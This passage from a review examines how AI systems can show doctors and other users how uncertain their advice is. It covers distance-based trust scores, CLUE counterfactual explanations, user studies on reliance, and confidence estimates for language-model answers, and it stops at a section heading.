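A program can also condense distances into one number. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a trust score that compares two of them:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The program first drops the most isolated cases from each class, so that one mislabelled patient can't make a class look close. Then it finds the nearest remaining case in each class. Suppose the model predicts "disease present", the nearest patient with the disease is at distance 2, and the nearest patient without it is at distance 5. The trust score is 5/2 = 2.5. If the model had predicted "disease absent", the score would be 2/5 = 0.4. A score below 1 means the case lies closer to a class the model did not predict.

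Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, advice with a high score matches the best possible classifier's prediction and advice with a low score doesn't. Advice with a high score can still be wrong. For Patient A, the best possible classifier might also predict "disease present", which would be wrong for 40% of patients like her.

On five standard datasets with relatively few measurements per case, the trust score was better than the model's own confidence at picking out right and wrong predictions. The advantage shrank as a network trained for longer and became more accurate. On image datasets, the trust score added little or nothing, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on the one with 100 classes essentially negative. They suggest showing the score to users but didn't test it with any.

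Because the trust score is a ratio, it can't show whether a patient is far from everyone. Suppose the nearest patient with the disease is 3 units from a healthy patient. A new patient can then be at most 3 units further from the healthy group than from the patient with the disease. If the new patient is 2 units from the patient with the disease, the trust score can be as high as 5/2 = 2.5, but if that distance is 20, the score can be at most 23/20 = 1.15. So a distant patient like B gets a low score, which is appropriate. But a familiar patient who lies between the two groups, at distances of 2 and 2.3, also gets 1.15, though the two patients need different responses.

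*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) corrects the model's confidence score by combining the neighbours with the model's own output. In a test on credit-card defaults, the method generally lowered the scores of wrong predictions, but it lowered them less in regions with few similar cases, the situation closest to Patient B's.

### A separate score for unfamiliarity

*ScatterUQ* (Li, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) measures the two kinds of doubt separately. It uses a network that represents each class by a prototype, the average embedding of several cases from that class. The probability of a class depends on how close the new case is to that class's prototype compared with the others. A separate outlier score gives the share of familiar cases that lie closer to their nearest prototype than the new case does, so a score of 0.99 means that 99% of familiar cases are closer. This score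 serves the same purpose as the band around a distance curve, but it compares one distance instead of 50.

The user sets two thresholds with sliders. If the outlier score exceeds the first, say 0.95, the program treats the case as unfamiliar and plots it beside examples from the nearest class. If the case is familiar but no class's probability reaches the second, say 70%, the program plots examples from the two most likely classes. Otherwise it plots examples from the predicted class. The program would treat patient B as unfamiliar, and for patients A and C it would plot examples from the two most likely classes.

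A separate outlier score is useful when a model gives a high probability to something unlike its training data. In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing tended to give handwritten digits a high probability of being sandals, perhaps because both have thin curved lines. A user who saw only that probability would think the model was sure, but the digits also got high outlier scores.

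Flattening embeddings onto a two-dimensional screen can make distant cases look close, so the evaluation measured how faithfully the plots represent distances. The researchers drew 600 small plots, each with one new case and examples from one or two classes. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most, worked best. The match between plotted and original distances averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for t-SNE, a popular method that concentrates on keeping close neighbours together. When the plots showed all the classes and hundreds of new cases at once, even principal component analysis scored only 0.80.

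Li, Jorgensen and colleagues left user tests to future work. *DeepLens* (2023) recruited 24 people, mostly graduate students, to test a tool that finds unfamiliar text in a dataset. But it compared the full tool with a version that lacked its clusters and highlighted words, and its users were inspecting datasets rather than deciding whether to follow advice about one person.

### Therapists and students assessing stroke patients

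Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, showed health workers a distance display. They recruited nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 20 novices, who were students or other health workers, and analysed results from 27 of the 29. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink, and rated the quality of the movement unaided. They later saw the model's advice and could change their ratings.

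Each participant used two displays, with 14 cases for each. The model was right on 10 of the 14. One display gave the model's highest class probability as a number. The other used a score based on distances and plotted the patient among her nearest neighbours and the class centres. Users could click on a neighbour to see pictures of that patient, or hover over a point to read about the case. Both displays also charted the three measurements that most influenced the advice.

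Participants gave 281 correct final ratings out of 378 (74.34%) with the distance display and 250 out of 378 (66.14%) with the number. The difference is about one correct rating per participant, and the paper reports it as highly significant (p < 0.01).

About half of that gap existed before participants saw the advice. Their unaided ratings were right 71% of the time on the cases they later judged with the distance display, and 67% of the time on the cases they later judged with the number. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points with the distance display and fell by about 1 point with the number. These changes differ by about 4 points, or half a case per person, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for that difference.

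Therapists didn't benefit from either display. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 77% with the distance display and from 71% to 69% with the numeric display. Since the model was right on only 71% of cases, therapists who could get 80% right alone had little to gain from following it more often. Novices improved from 66% to 72% with the distance display.

The experiment also cannot show that distance caused the improvement, because the display changed how the program computed the score, added a plot, and showed users past patients. In the heartbeat study, physicians used similar past cases to question wrong advice without seeing any distances, so the examples alone might account for the gain. The plot may also have misrepresented distances, because Lee and Tok made it with t-SNE, which can distort them when it reduces data to two dimensions.

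### Less rejection of good advice

The paper's appendix divides the ratings by whether the advice was right and whether the participant followed it. Its percentages correspond to these counts.

| Final rating | Number | Distance display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 214 | 238 |
| Rejected right advice | 79 | 44 |
| Followed wrong advice | 49 | 53 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 36 | 43 |

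Participants accepted wrong advice slightly more often with the distance display (14.02% of all ratings, compared with 12.96%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They rejected correct advice much less often. The display was meant to show the model's uncertainty, but it seems to have worked mainly by making people more willing to follow the model's advice.

The counts don't quite match the study's design. Each of 27 people got four wrong pieces of advice, or 108 in total, but the table has only 85 for the number and 96 for the distance display. The table has no row for people who rejected wrong advice but still chose a wrong rating, so the paper may have counted those ratings as rejections of right advice.

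| Rate | Number | Distance display |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, from the table as printed | 58% | 55% |
| Over-reliance, if the missing cases are misplaced | 45% | 49% |
| Under-reliance, from the table as printed | 27% | 16% |
| Under-reliance, if the missing cases are misplaced | 21% | 12% |

Either way, under-reliance fell by around two-fifths and over-reliance hardly moved.

The paper's figures for changed ratings are less useful. Only among participants who had first experimented with thresholds, as described below, did the distance display reduce harmful changes by the 7.14 points given in the abstract. Across all participants, the reduction was about 2 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.24). According to the paper, participants changed 40.48% of their ratings to correct ones with the distance display. That can't mean they corrected wrong first answers, because only 29% of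 their first answers were wrong.

Eleven participants said they preferred the number, nine preferred the distance display and seven had no preference. One therapist called the number "faster and easier to read".

### A distance score that loses the distance

Lee and Tok's formula has the same weakness as the trust score. For each class, the program takes the distance d from the case to the centre of the class and computes 1 − d/d_max, where d_max is the largest distance observed. It then turns the results into shares that add up to 100%, in the same way that a neural network turns raw values into probabilities:

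score = e^(1 − d/d_max) / Σ e^(1 − d_j/d_max)

The denominator sums over all the classes, and d_j is the distance to the centre of class j. The table shows an example with three classes.

| Case | Distances to the three centres, as shares of d_max | Score for the nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| At one centre, as far as possible from the others | 0, 1, 1 | 58% |
| Fairly close to one class | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 41% |
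| Half of d_max further from every class | 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 41% |
| Equally near all three | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 33% |
| Equally far from all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 33% |

Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the score unchanged, because the extra distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The score therefore shows whether a case is closer to one class than to the others, but not whether it is close to any of them, so Patient B could get the same score as a familiar patient.

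With three classes, the score also cannot exceed 58% unless a new case is further away than d_max. The paper describes dividing by d_max as a form of calibration. But the model's agreement with the therapist's ratings was about 82% on a measure that balances false alarms against misses, so a score that never passes 58% must be too low on average.

This ceiling also distorts the paper's test of which score best finds uncertain cases. The researchers tried 21 thresholds from 0 to 100%. At each one, they replaced the model's rating with a therapist's whenever the score was below the threshold. They then averaged the accuracy across all 21 thresholds. With three classes, the highest possible distance score is 58%, so every case goes to the therapist at the nine thresholds from 60% up. Accuracy at those thresholds is perfect if the therapist's rating counts as the truth.

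Even a score drawn at random between 33% and 58% would do well on this test. It would hand over no cases at the seven lowest thresholds, leaving accuracy at 82%, and about half of them on average at the next five, for roughly 91%. At the other nine it would hand over every case, for 100%, so its average accuracy would be about 92%. The paper reports 93.63% for the distance score and 82.86% for the model's highest probability. But the appendix gives the distance score 89.21% on one kind of rating and 94.14% on the other, which average 91.7%. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the distance score finds uncertain cases better than chance. A fair comparison would hand over the same number of cases under each score.

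### Letting users choose what to delegate

Before they saw the advice, participants in Lee and Tok's experiment also chose which cases to delegate to the model. One group first tried different thresholds and saw how accurate the model had been on past cases that scored above each one. In the paper's example, the model was right on only 54.55% of the cases above a threshold of 60%, which should keep a user from assuming that a score of 60% or more means reliable advice. The other group did not do this exercise and used a default threshold of 40%.

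Lee and Tok suggest that trying thresholds reduced over-reliance. With the number, participants who had tried them accepted wrong advice in 10.71% of all ratings, compared with 14.29% for those who hadn't. With the distance display, the figures were 12.86% and 14.71%. The paper reports that 12 people tried thresholds and 15 didn't, but its percentages and list of participants fit 10 and 17. The larger difference means that the average person accepted 1.5 wrong pieces of advice instead of 2, which could easily happen by chance in groups of that size.

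The exercise also seems to have taken time. People who had tried thresholds spent about 12 minutes on their ratings with the model's help, compared with 7 minutes unaided (p = 0.07). The others took 6.5 minutes with help and 8 without. Still, therapists rated the exercise as the most useful part of the system, at 6.0 out of 7. Unlike a score on a single case, it shows them how the model performed when it was equally confident.

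Delegation by threshold works only if the score measures the problem the user is worried about. A therapist who delegates every case that scores above 40% on the distance formula would also delegate a patient who is far from every case the model has seen but slightly closer to one class. An outlier score like the one in *ScatterUQ* would be a better filter for such patients, and a second threshold on the probability could hold back patients who resemble earlier cases but whose prediction is uncertain.

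### Telling people that a case is unfamiliar

Park and colleagues tested a simpler display on 192 members of the public. They converted a measure of unfamiliarity into a number from 0 to 100, scaled so that 95% of familiar cases scored at least 90. Each participant judged 24 scenarios, half of them with the number. Each scenario paired a diagnosis with a photograph of a skin lesion, a lung recording or a plot of someone's movements. Participants said how much they trusted the diagnosis and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

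Participants trusted results with high numbers more than results without a number, and results with low numbers less. Their willingness to act changed in the same directions, but by less. They also learned, to some extent, which inputs the model could handle. When they were asked to pick from a set of five the inputs that would score high, their choices overlapped moderately well with the correct ones, and better for photographs than for sounds or movements.

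The study doesn't show whether anyone's decisions improved, because it measured stated trust in imaginary situations. Some of the unfamiliar inputs may also have looked wrong to participants regardless of the number shown. Park and colleagues propose assigning the numbers at random to separate the effect of the number from the effect of how the input looks.

The number's name, "confidence score", could mislead people badly. Patient A resembles past patients, so she would probably score above 90 even though the advice has only a 60% chance of being right. A doctor who read that score as a probability would be much too sure of the advice. A label such as "similarity to past patients" would be safer, with the 60% shown beside the score.

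Neither this experiment nor Lee and Tok's tests a distance curve on its own. A researcher could do so by giving all participants the same advice, calibrated score and count of outcomes among the neighbours, and showing only half of them the curve and its usual band. The cases would have to include patients like A and patients like B, and participants would need the option of ordering a test or asking a specialist.

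### When nobody warns the user

People might not need a warning that a case is unlike a model's training data if they already rely on the model less for such cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether they do, with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. Two tasks used different sets of records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release or reoffend. The researchers trained those models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and used younger ones as the unfamiliar cases. In the third task, the model predicted a person's profession from a biography, and the unfamiliar biographies were shorter than any in its training data.

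Each participant judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases, without being told which were which. The table shows how accurate people and the model were when working separately.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

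On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people with help still weren't detectably more accurate than the model. The model's drop in accuracy on unfamiliar cases can explain at least part of why the gap shrank. Younger defendants also seem to have been harder to judge in general, since people working alone got fewer of them right too.

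In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model less often on cases unfamiliar to it, and accepted less of its wrong advice. In the profession task, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin also found that people relied on a model more when cases were unfamiliar to it, although it was less accurate on those cases.

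One likely reason for the mixed results is that people can't tell which cases are unfamiliar to a model. A 22-year-old defendant or a short biography looks ordinary to a person. This is also the best argument for displaying distance, because the display gives users relevant information they can't get any other way.

But a warning helps only if the user has something better to rely on. In the profession task, the model was right on 76.6% of the unfamiliar biographies, while people working alone got 68.4% right. If a display had led them to ignore the advice on every unfamiliar biography, they would have got about eight fewer right in every 100. On the release task, ignoring the advice would have made almost no difference. Likewise, if B's doctor can't find any other evidence, the model's 60% may still be better than her own guess.

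## Which features make the model unsure

Patient C closely resembles patients in the model's training data, so a distance display would not warn her doctor. Her doctor needs to know that the model's uncertainty comes from one blood test. Many programs can already show which measurements led to the advice, but a different measurement may be causing the uncertainty.

### The advice and the doubt

Suppose C's blood reading is 41 and the model puts her risk at 60%. If her other measurements stayed the same, a reading of 32 would give a risk of 4%, a reading of 40 would give 50%, and a reading of 50 would give 98%.

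A feature attribution splits such an estimate into a contribution from each measurement, compared with a typical patient. If a typical patient has a reading of 40 and a risk of 50%, C's fever might add 25 points, her youth might subtract 25, and the blood test might add 10. The blood test is the measurement to repeat, because it can be off by several units, while her doctor already knows her age and can easily check her temperature. But a bar chart of these contributions would draw attention to her fever and her age, because the blood test would have the shortest bar.

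In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found that its predictions depended only on age and previous convictions. The other five features could make the model more or less confident but never changed the prediction.

They argue that when a model is unsure, a program should explain why it is unsure instead of explaining its advice. An unsure model's advice can depend on chance details of its training, such as the random numbers a network started from, and an explanation of that advice will reflect the same details.

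### How CLUE searches for the source of the doubt

Antorán and colleagues propose Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that searches for a small, realistic change to a case that would make the model more certain. It needs a second neural network, a variational autoencoder, trained on past cases to compress each one into a short code and rebuild it. This network keeps the search close to patients who could plausibly exist.

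1. The program compresses C's record into a code.
2. It rebuilds a patient from the code, then measures how unsure the model is about this patient and how much the patient differs from C.
3. It adjusts the code slightly to reduce the sum of those two numbers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the sum stops falling noticeably, or 35 times at most.
5. It compares the final patient with C and highlights the measurements that changed.

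The sum is

L(z) = H(x_z) + d(x_z, x_0),

where z is the code, x_z is the patient rebuilt from it, x_0 is the original patient, H is the model's uncertainty and d is the distance between the two patients. For a yes-or-no question with an estimated risk p, H can be the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when the risk is 50%. The distance adds up the changes in all the measurements, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. The table uses a weight of 0.03 per unit of C's blood reading.

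| Blood reading | Estimated risk | Uncertainty | Distance from C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (C herself) | 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 4% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 60 | Over 99% | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The reading of 50 has the lowest sum, so the screen would show C's blood reading rising from 41 to 50. This shows only that the model would be surer with a higher reading, but a doctor might take it as a hint that C has the disease. A repeat test could just as well give 32. Antorán and colleagues run the search from several slightly different codes to get several answers, and a screen for C should show one from each side of the line.

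If a program could change the measurements freely, it might make the model certain by choosing values that no real patient could have. Local sensitivity, one of the methods the paper compares with CLUE, takes a single step in the direction that reduces the uncertainty fastest. On a handwritten digit, this produced what looked like random noise, while CLUE redrew the lower part of the digit.

CLUE's advantage was less consistent on data with few measurements per case. The researchers tested the methods on artificial cases whose true uncertainty they knew, and scored each method on how much uncertainty its changes removed and how small those changes were. CLUE did best on images of digits, which have 784 pixels each, but another method did better on law students' records, which have four measurements each.

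CLUE would produce an answer for Patients A and B too. For B, the answer would be a more ordinary patient, so the highlights would show what makes B unusual, and repeating the tests probably wouldn't change that. For A, CLUE would have to change her measurements a lot, because patients similar to her are just as hard to predict. To tell a case like A from one like C, the doctor has to compare each highlighted change with the test's margin of error, so the screen should show that margin.

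### Predicting when the model will be unsure

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on machine-learning graduate students, using data on law students' grades and on reoffending. Each question showed one case the model was unsure about and a second it was certain about. Participants then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. Four groups of ten people answered 18 questions each, and the groups differed only in where the second case came from.

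| Source of the "certain" case | All questions | Questions where the model was certain | Questions where it was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Chosen at random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% |

People shown CLUE's examples did better than the other groups only on questions where the model was certain. The other groups answered "unsure" most of the time, so they were usually right when the model was unsure. CLUE's examples helped people tell what would remove the model's uncertainty.

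The overall lead of 20 percentage points amounts to between three and four questions per person. The paper reports extremely small p-values for this lead, but its test assumes that the answers are independent, and according to the paper they may not be.

Participants predicted when the model would be unsure. They didn't predict anyone's grades or reoffending, or choose whether to follow the model's advice. A doctor who can see the model's confidence score doesn't need to predict how sure it is. CLUE could help her by pointing to a test worth repeating, but this experiment didn't measure whether it helps people choose better tests.

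### Rules and examples for insulin doses

There is more evidence about explanations of the advice, and some of these explanations resemble what C's doctor needs. A contrastive explanation shows why the program gave one piece of advice and not another, for example, "With a reading below 40, the advice would have been 'disease absent'." Because C's reading is only just above 40, her doctor can also see from this explanation that the doubt comes from the reading.

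In an experiment in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), healthy people imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. They got advice from a fictitious program, based on factors such as temperature, exercise and sleep. One group saw rules that stated where the advice would change. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. A third group saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

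The first experiment tested how well people understood the program. After 18 practice situations, 45 people predicted its advice in 30 new ones and chose which of three factors had decided it. Rules made people better at choosing the factor, although people without explanations already chose correctly nearly 70% of the time. Neither kind of explanation detectably improved predictions of the advice. Compared with having no explanation, seeing rules also made people feel that they understood the program better, but there was no detectable link between how well people thought they understood it and how well they performed.

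In the second experiment, another 45 people chose doses with advice that was right two-thirds of the time. Some of the program's thresholds were wrong. For instance, it raised the dose for heat only above 31°C instead of 26°C. Participants learned during practice whether each decision was correct, so someone who saw the program's rule could in principle have spotted the mistake.

Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither detectably improved their decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong. They didn't count right and wrong advice separately, but their results imply that much of the extra advice people followed was wrong. People chose between two doses, so if they followed ten more pieces of advice and their accuracy stayed the same, five of the ten must have been wrong. Accuracy rose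 slightly in the experiment, so probably a little under half of the extra advice was wrong.

### How people reason with features and examples

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to 26 people thinking aloud as they used explanations of a model's advice. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a biography. Everyone answered 16 questions alone, then again with the model's advice. For eight questions, the screen showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the advice. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

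The researchers picked questions that the model got right 62.5% of the time, below its usual 75 to 81%. Participants got 71% right with the examples and about 62% with the feature contributions. The paper's breakdown of the answers, combined over both tasks, shows where the difference arose.

| Explanation | Right advice: final answers correct | Wrong advice: first answers correct | Wrong advice: final answers correct |
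|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | 114 of 130 | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |
| Two similar cases | 114 of 130 | 38 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

When the advice was right, people did equally well whether they were shown feature contributions or examples. When it was wrong, people shown feature contributions had a net loss of about half their correct answers, while those shown examples lost few.

Chen and colleagues describe three ways people came to reject advice. Some had a strong opinion about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Some used their knowledge of the features to find fault with the explanation. Others saw a sign that the model was unreliable for the case at hand.

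The feature contributions seem to have interfered with people's own opinions. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less", and another skimmed the colours instead of reading the biography. Some people who had answered correctly on their own told the researcher they had little idea of the answer, then deferred to wrong advice. The physicians who used highlighted heartbeats in the earlier study also talked themselves into accepting wrong advice.

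The examples left people freer to read the case first, and people sometimes learned from them what to look for. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did the two similar biographies, both of professors. The participant therefore rightly rejected "teacher".

The examples also showed participants the model's past mistakes. When the advice was wrong and the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, participants gave the right answer 20 times out of 23. When it had been wrong about one, they were right 5 times out of 22, and when it had been wrong about neither, 9 times out of 33. The model was never wrong about both examples when its advice was right. So although the examples were meant to explain the advice, much of their benefit seems to have come from this sign of uncertainty. A program could show it directly by counting the model's errors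 among the most similar cases.

The sign appeared in fewer than a third of the cases with wrong advice. Of the 26 participants, 42% called themselves experts in machine learning, and people who know less about it might overlook the sign. Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory. They also had no group that saw advice and a confidence score without an explanation, so we can't tell from their study whether the examples would add anything to a score. Bansal and colleagues made that comparison using highlighted words as the explanation and found no detectable gain.

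### Asking what would change the advice

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a case that would alter the model's output. Seven therapists and ten laypeople rated stroke patients' movements. One display charted the three measurements that most influenced the model's advice. The other also described in words what would change that advice. In one example, lower values for a shoulder and an elbow measurement would have changed the model's rating from a full range of motion to a limited one.

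With either display, people did better than they did alone when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. The counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong advice by 21% compared with the chart. The table shows the fall in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.

| Participants | Fall with the chart | Fall with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
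| Laypeople | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

Lee and Chew had expected the counterfactuals to make people examine the advice more critically. People may also have trusted the model less, since their average trust was 45 out of 100 with the counterfactuals and 74 with the chart. Lee and Chew treat 45 as better calibrated because only three of the eight pieces of advice were right, but a display that makes people more sceptical will look good in an experiment where most of the advice is wrong. In ordinary testing, the same model had F1 scores of 93 and 79 out of 100 on the two parts of the task, so a trust of 74 might be better calibrated in normal use.

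A counterfactual can give a range of values instead of a single one. C's doctor would learn more from a screen saying that any reading below 40 would have changed the advice than from one mentioning only a reading of 39. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on a model more when they saw counterfactuals with ranges than when they saw no explanation, while counterfactuals with single values had no significant effect. The advantage disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants.

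A program could also show reasons against its own advice when the user seems too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tried this by showing a counter-explanation only when people rated their trust above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in almost all the settings tested. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), by contrast, written explanations led to severe over-reliance among clinical experts, although they could help when combined with a map of the parts of the image that influenced the advice. The explanations were most useful when they and the advice were both right or both wrong.

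These experiments tested explanations of the model's advice, or arguments against it, so they are only indirect evidence about explaining why the model is unsure. C's doctor would still need to learn that the blood test is imprecise.

### When the measurements themselves are uncertain

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied imprecise measurements directly. Participants played inspectors who accepted or rejected wines using a program that predicted a quality score from five chemical readings. The alcohol and vinegar readings were uncertain, and the screen showed by how much. The researchers compared two ways of accounting for this uncertainty in a chart of each reading's contribution to the score.

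The first method shows the uncertainty by drawing many possible true values for a reading, calculating the contribution for each, and displaying the spread. In a pilot study, many people couldn't read curves of this spread, so the main study showed it as a number with a plus-or-minus sign.

The second method suppresses the uncertain readings by shrinking their contributions and giving more weight to the others. In one example, alcohol's contribution fell from 2.5 to 1.3 points and sulphites' contribution rose from 0.9 to 1.4. The program's prediction stayed the same, and participants could switch back to the original contributions.

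Wang and colleagues report that showing the uncertainty helped people understand the system but took more time and didn't improve their decisions. Suppressing the uncertainty increased their trust and confidence and led to better decisions. However, every prediction in the experiment correctly indicated whether to accept or reject the wine. Someone who always followed the system would have made no mistakes, so anything that increased trust was likely to help, and the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance.

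Suppression would be a poor choice for Patient C. The blood test is her least certain measurement, so suppression would shrink its bar in the chart further, even though the model's 60% would depend on it just as much. Wang and colleagues also describe a way to retrain the model so that it relies less on uncertain readings. The smaller bar would then be accurate, but if no other measurement could separate C's neighbours, the model would lose its best evidence.

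Showing how much the uncertainty in each reading affects the estimate would help C's doctor more. If C's true blood value could be anywhere from 38 to 44, the model's estimate could range from about 31% to 83%. If the possible error in her temperature changed the estimate by only two percentage points, the doctor would know to repeat the blood test.

### When the explanation names the wrong feature

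A program that looks for differences will usually find some, even if they don't matter. Suppose a hospital records 200 measurements that have nothing to do with a disease. If a program compares Patient A's 30 neighbours who had the disease with the 20 who didn't, about 10 of the measurements will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The screen could show any of them as the reason the model is unsure about her. C's blood test is far more convincing because it separates all 30 from all 20, which would almost never happen by chance. A designer can guard against false differences by checking whether each one also appears in patients the program didn't use to find it.

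CLUE can introduce irrelevant differences between the real patient and the rebuilt one. If its second network is too simple to reproduce the unusual details of a case, the rebuilt patient looks more ordinary. Antorán and colleagues found that the highlights then showed the details the network had failed to reproduce, whether or not they were related to the model's uncertainty.

Even real differences between two cases can be hard to interpret when there are several. In a sample question from the CLUE study, the two defendants differed in race, number of previous convictions and whether they had reoffended before. A user who saw only this pair couldn't tell which difference made the model more certain.

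Measurements that rise and fall together cause a similar problem. If two markers of inflammation carry nearly the same information, a model may learn to rely mostly on one. The display will then highlight that one, though an equally accurate model might have relied on the other. If the model uses both, the display might highlight neither. CLUE highlights a numerical measurement only if it moves by at least 15 percentile points, so it would not highlight either marker if each moved by 10. A designer could avoid this by grouping related tests.

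People may also read an explanation as a claim about what causes the disease. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) says that counterfactuals explain a system's behaviour only "in a narrow causal sense", by identifying which inputs caused its decision. If a bank's program would have approved a loan had the applicant's income been higher, that doesn't mean a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. Several participants in the insulin experiments noticed that the explanations lacked a causal rationale, and van der Waa and colleagues think this may be why people struggled to apply the explanations to new situations.

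A doctor who made this mistake with Patient C might give her a drug that lowers her blood reading from 41 to 32. The model would then put her risk at 4%, but if the disease raises the reading, she would still have the disease. Repeating the test is safer because it changes only what the doctor knows about her blood.

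## Uncertainty marked in answers from language models

Patient C's doctor could also put her question to a language model, a program that writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. She would get several paragraphs instead of a single prediction. Suppose the answer makes four claims.

| Claim | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| A reading of 41 is above the usual limit | 99% |
| The test can be off by several units | 95% |
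| A repeat test carries little risk | 98% |
| The treatment is safe with her other medicines | 60% |

If errors in the four claims are unrelated, the whole answer has a 55% chance of being right. The average chance for a single claim is 88%. A program could reasonably show either number above the answer, but the doctor couldn't tell from either one that the last claim needs to be looked up. Longer answers make this worse, since 20 claims that are each 97% likely to be right have only a 54% chance of all being right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) says that a single score for a long answer is hard to interpret because the answer can mix well-supported facts with guesses and errors.

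### What the estimates measure

The most fine-grained uncertainty estimates apply to single words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it wrote a word in three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, a program can estimate the word's probability as their geometric mean, 71%, which makes its uncertainty 29%.

The probability a language model assigns to each word of its answer measures how predictable the wording is. When "doctor" and "physician" both fit, the model splits probability between them, so each word gets a lower probability even though the choice makes no difference to the facts. A model can also give every word of a common myth a high probability.

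A program can score a claim by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers contain the claim. If 6 out of 10 answers say a treatment is safe, that claim gets 60%. The score measures how consistent the model is, so a false claim that it repeats every time gets 100%. *DECK* (2026) calls such errors "entrenched". It also notes that matching claims across answers is unsolved when the model rephrases or reorders them.

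The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to end each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and users can also request one percentage for the whole answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that rewording a request without changing its meaning moved the scores enough to change which answers passed a threshold.

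Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results for the same choice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out. One model, GPT-4.1, picked the right piece 53% of the time. Its average confidence was 97% when calculated from its word probabilities and 55% when it was asked to state a probability.

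The stated probabilities were about right on average, but they were hardly better than the word probabilities at separating right choices from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong choice, the stated probability was higher for the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the word probabilities and 50% for guessing. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed.

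### What readers think the model knows

Most people who use a language model see none of these estimates and have to judge its answers from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from three models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

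When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. So the models' probabilities held useful information that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also varied in length. For one model, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the phrase, in about 9 words. People's confidence followed the phrases closely. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

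Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that hedges when it should by keeping only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's probability. People's confidence in these responses was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful and still be unable to find a better one. Participants could consult only the model's explanation, whereas a doctor could look the answer up.

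### "I'm not sure, but"

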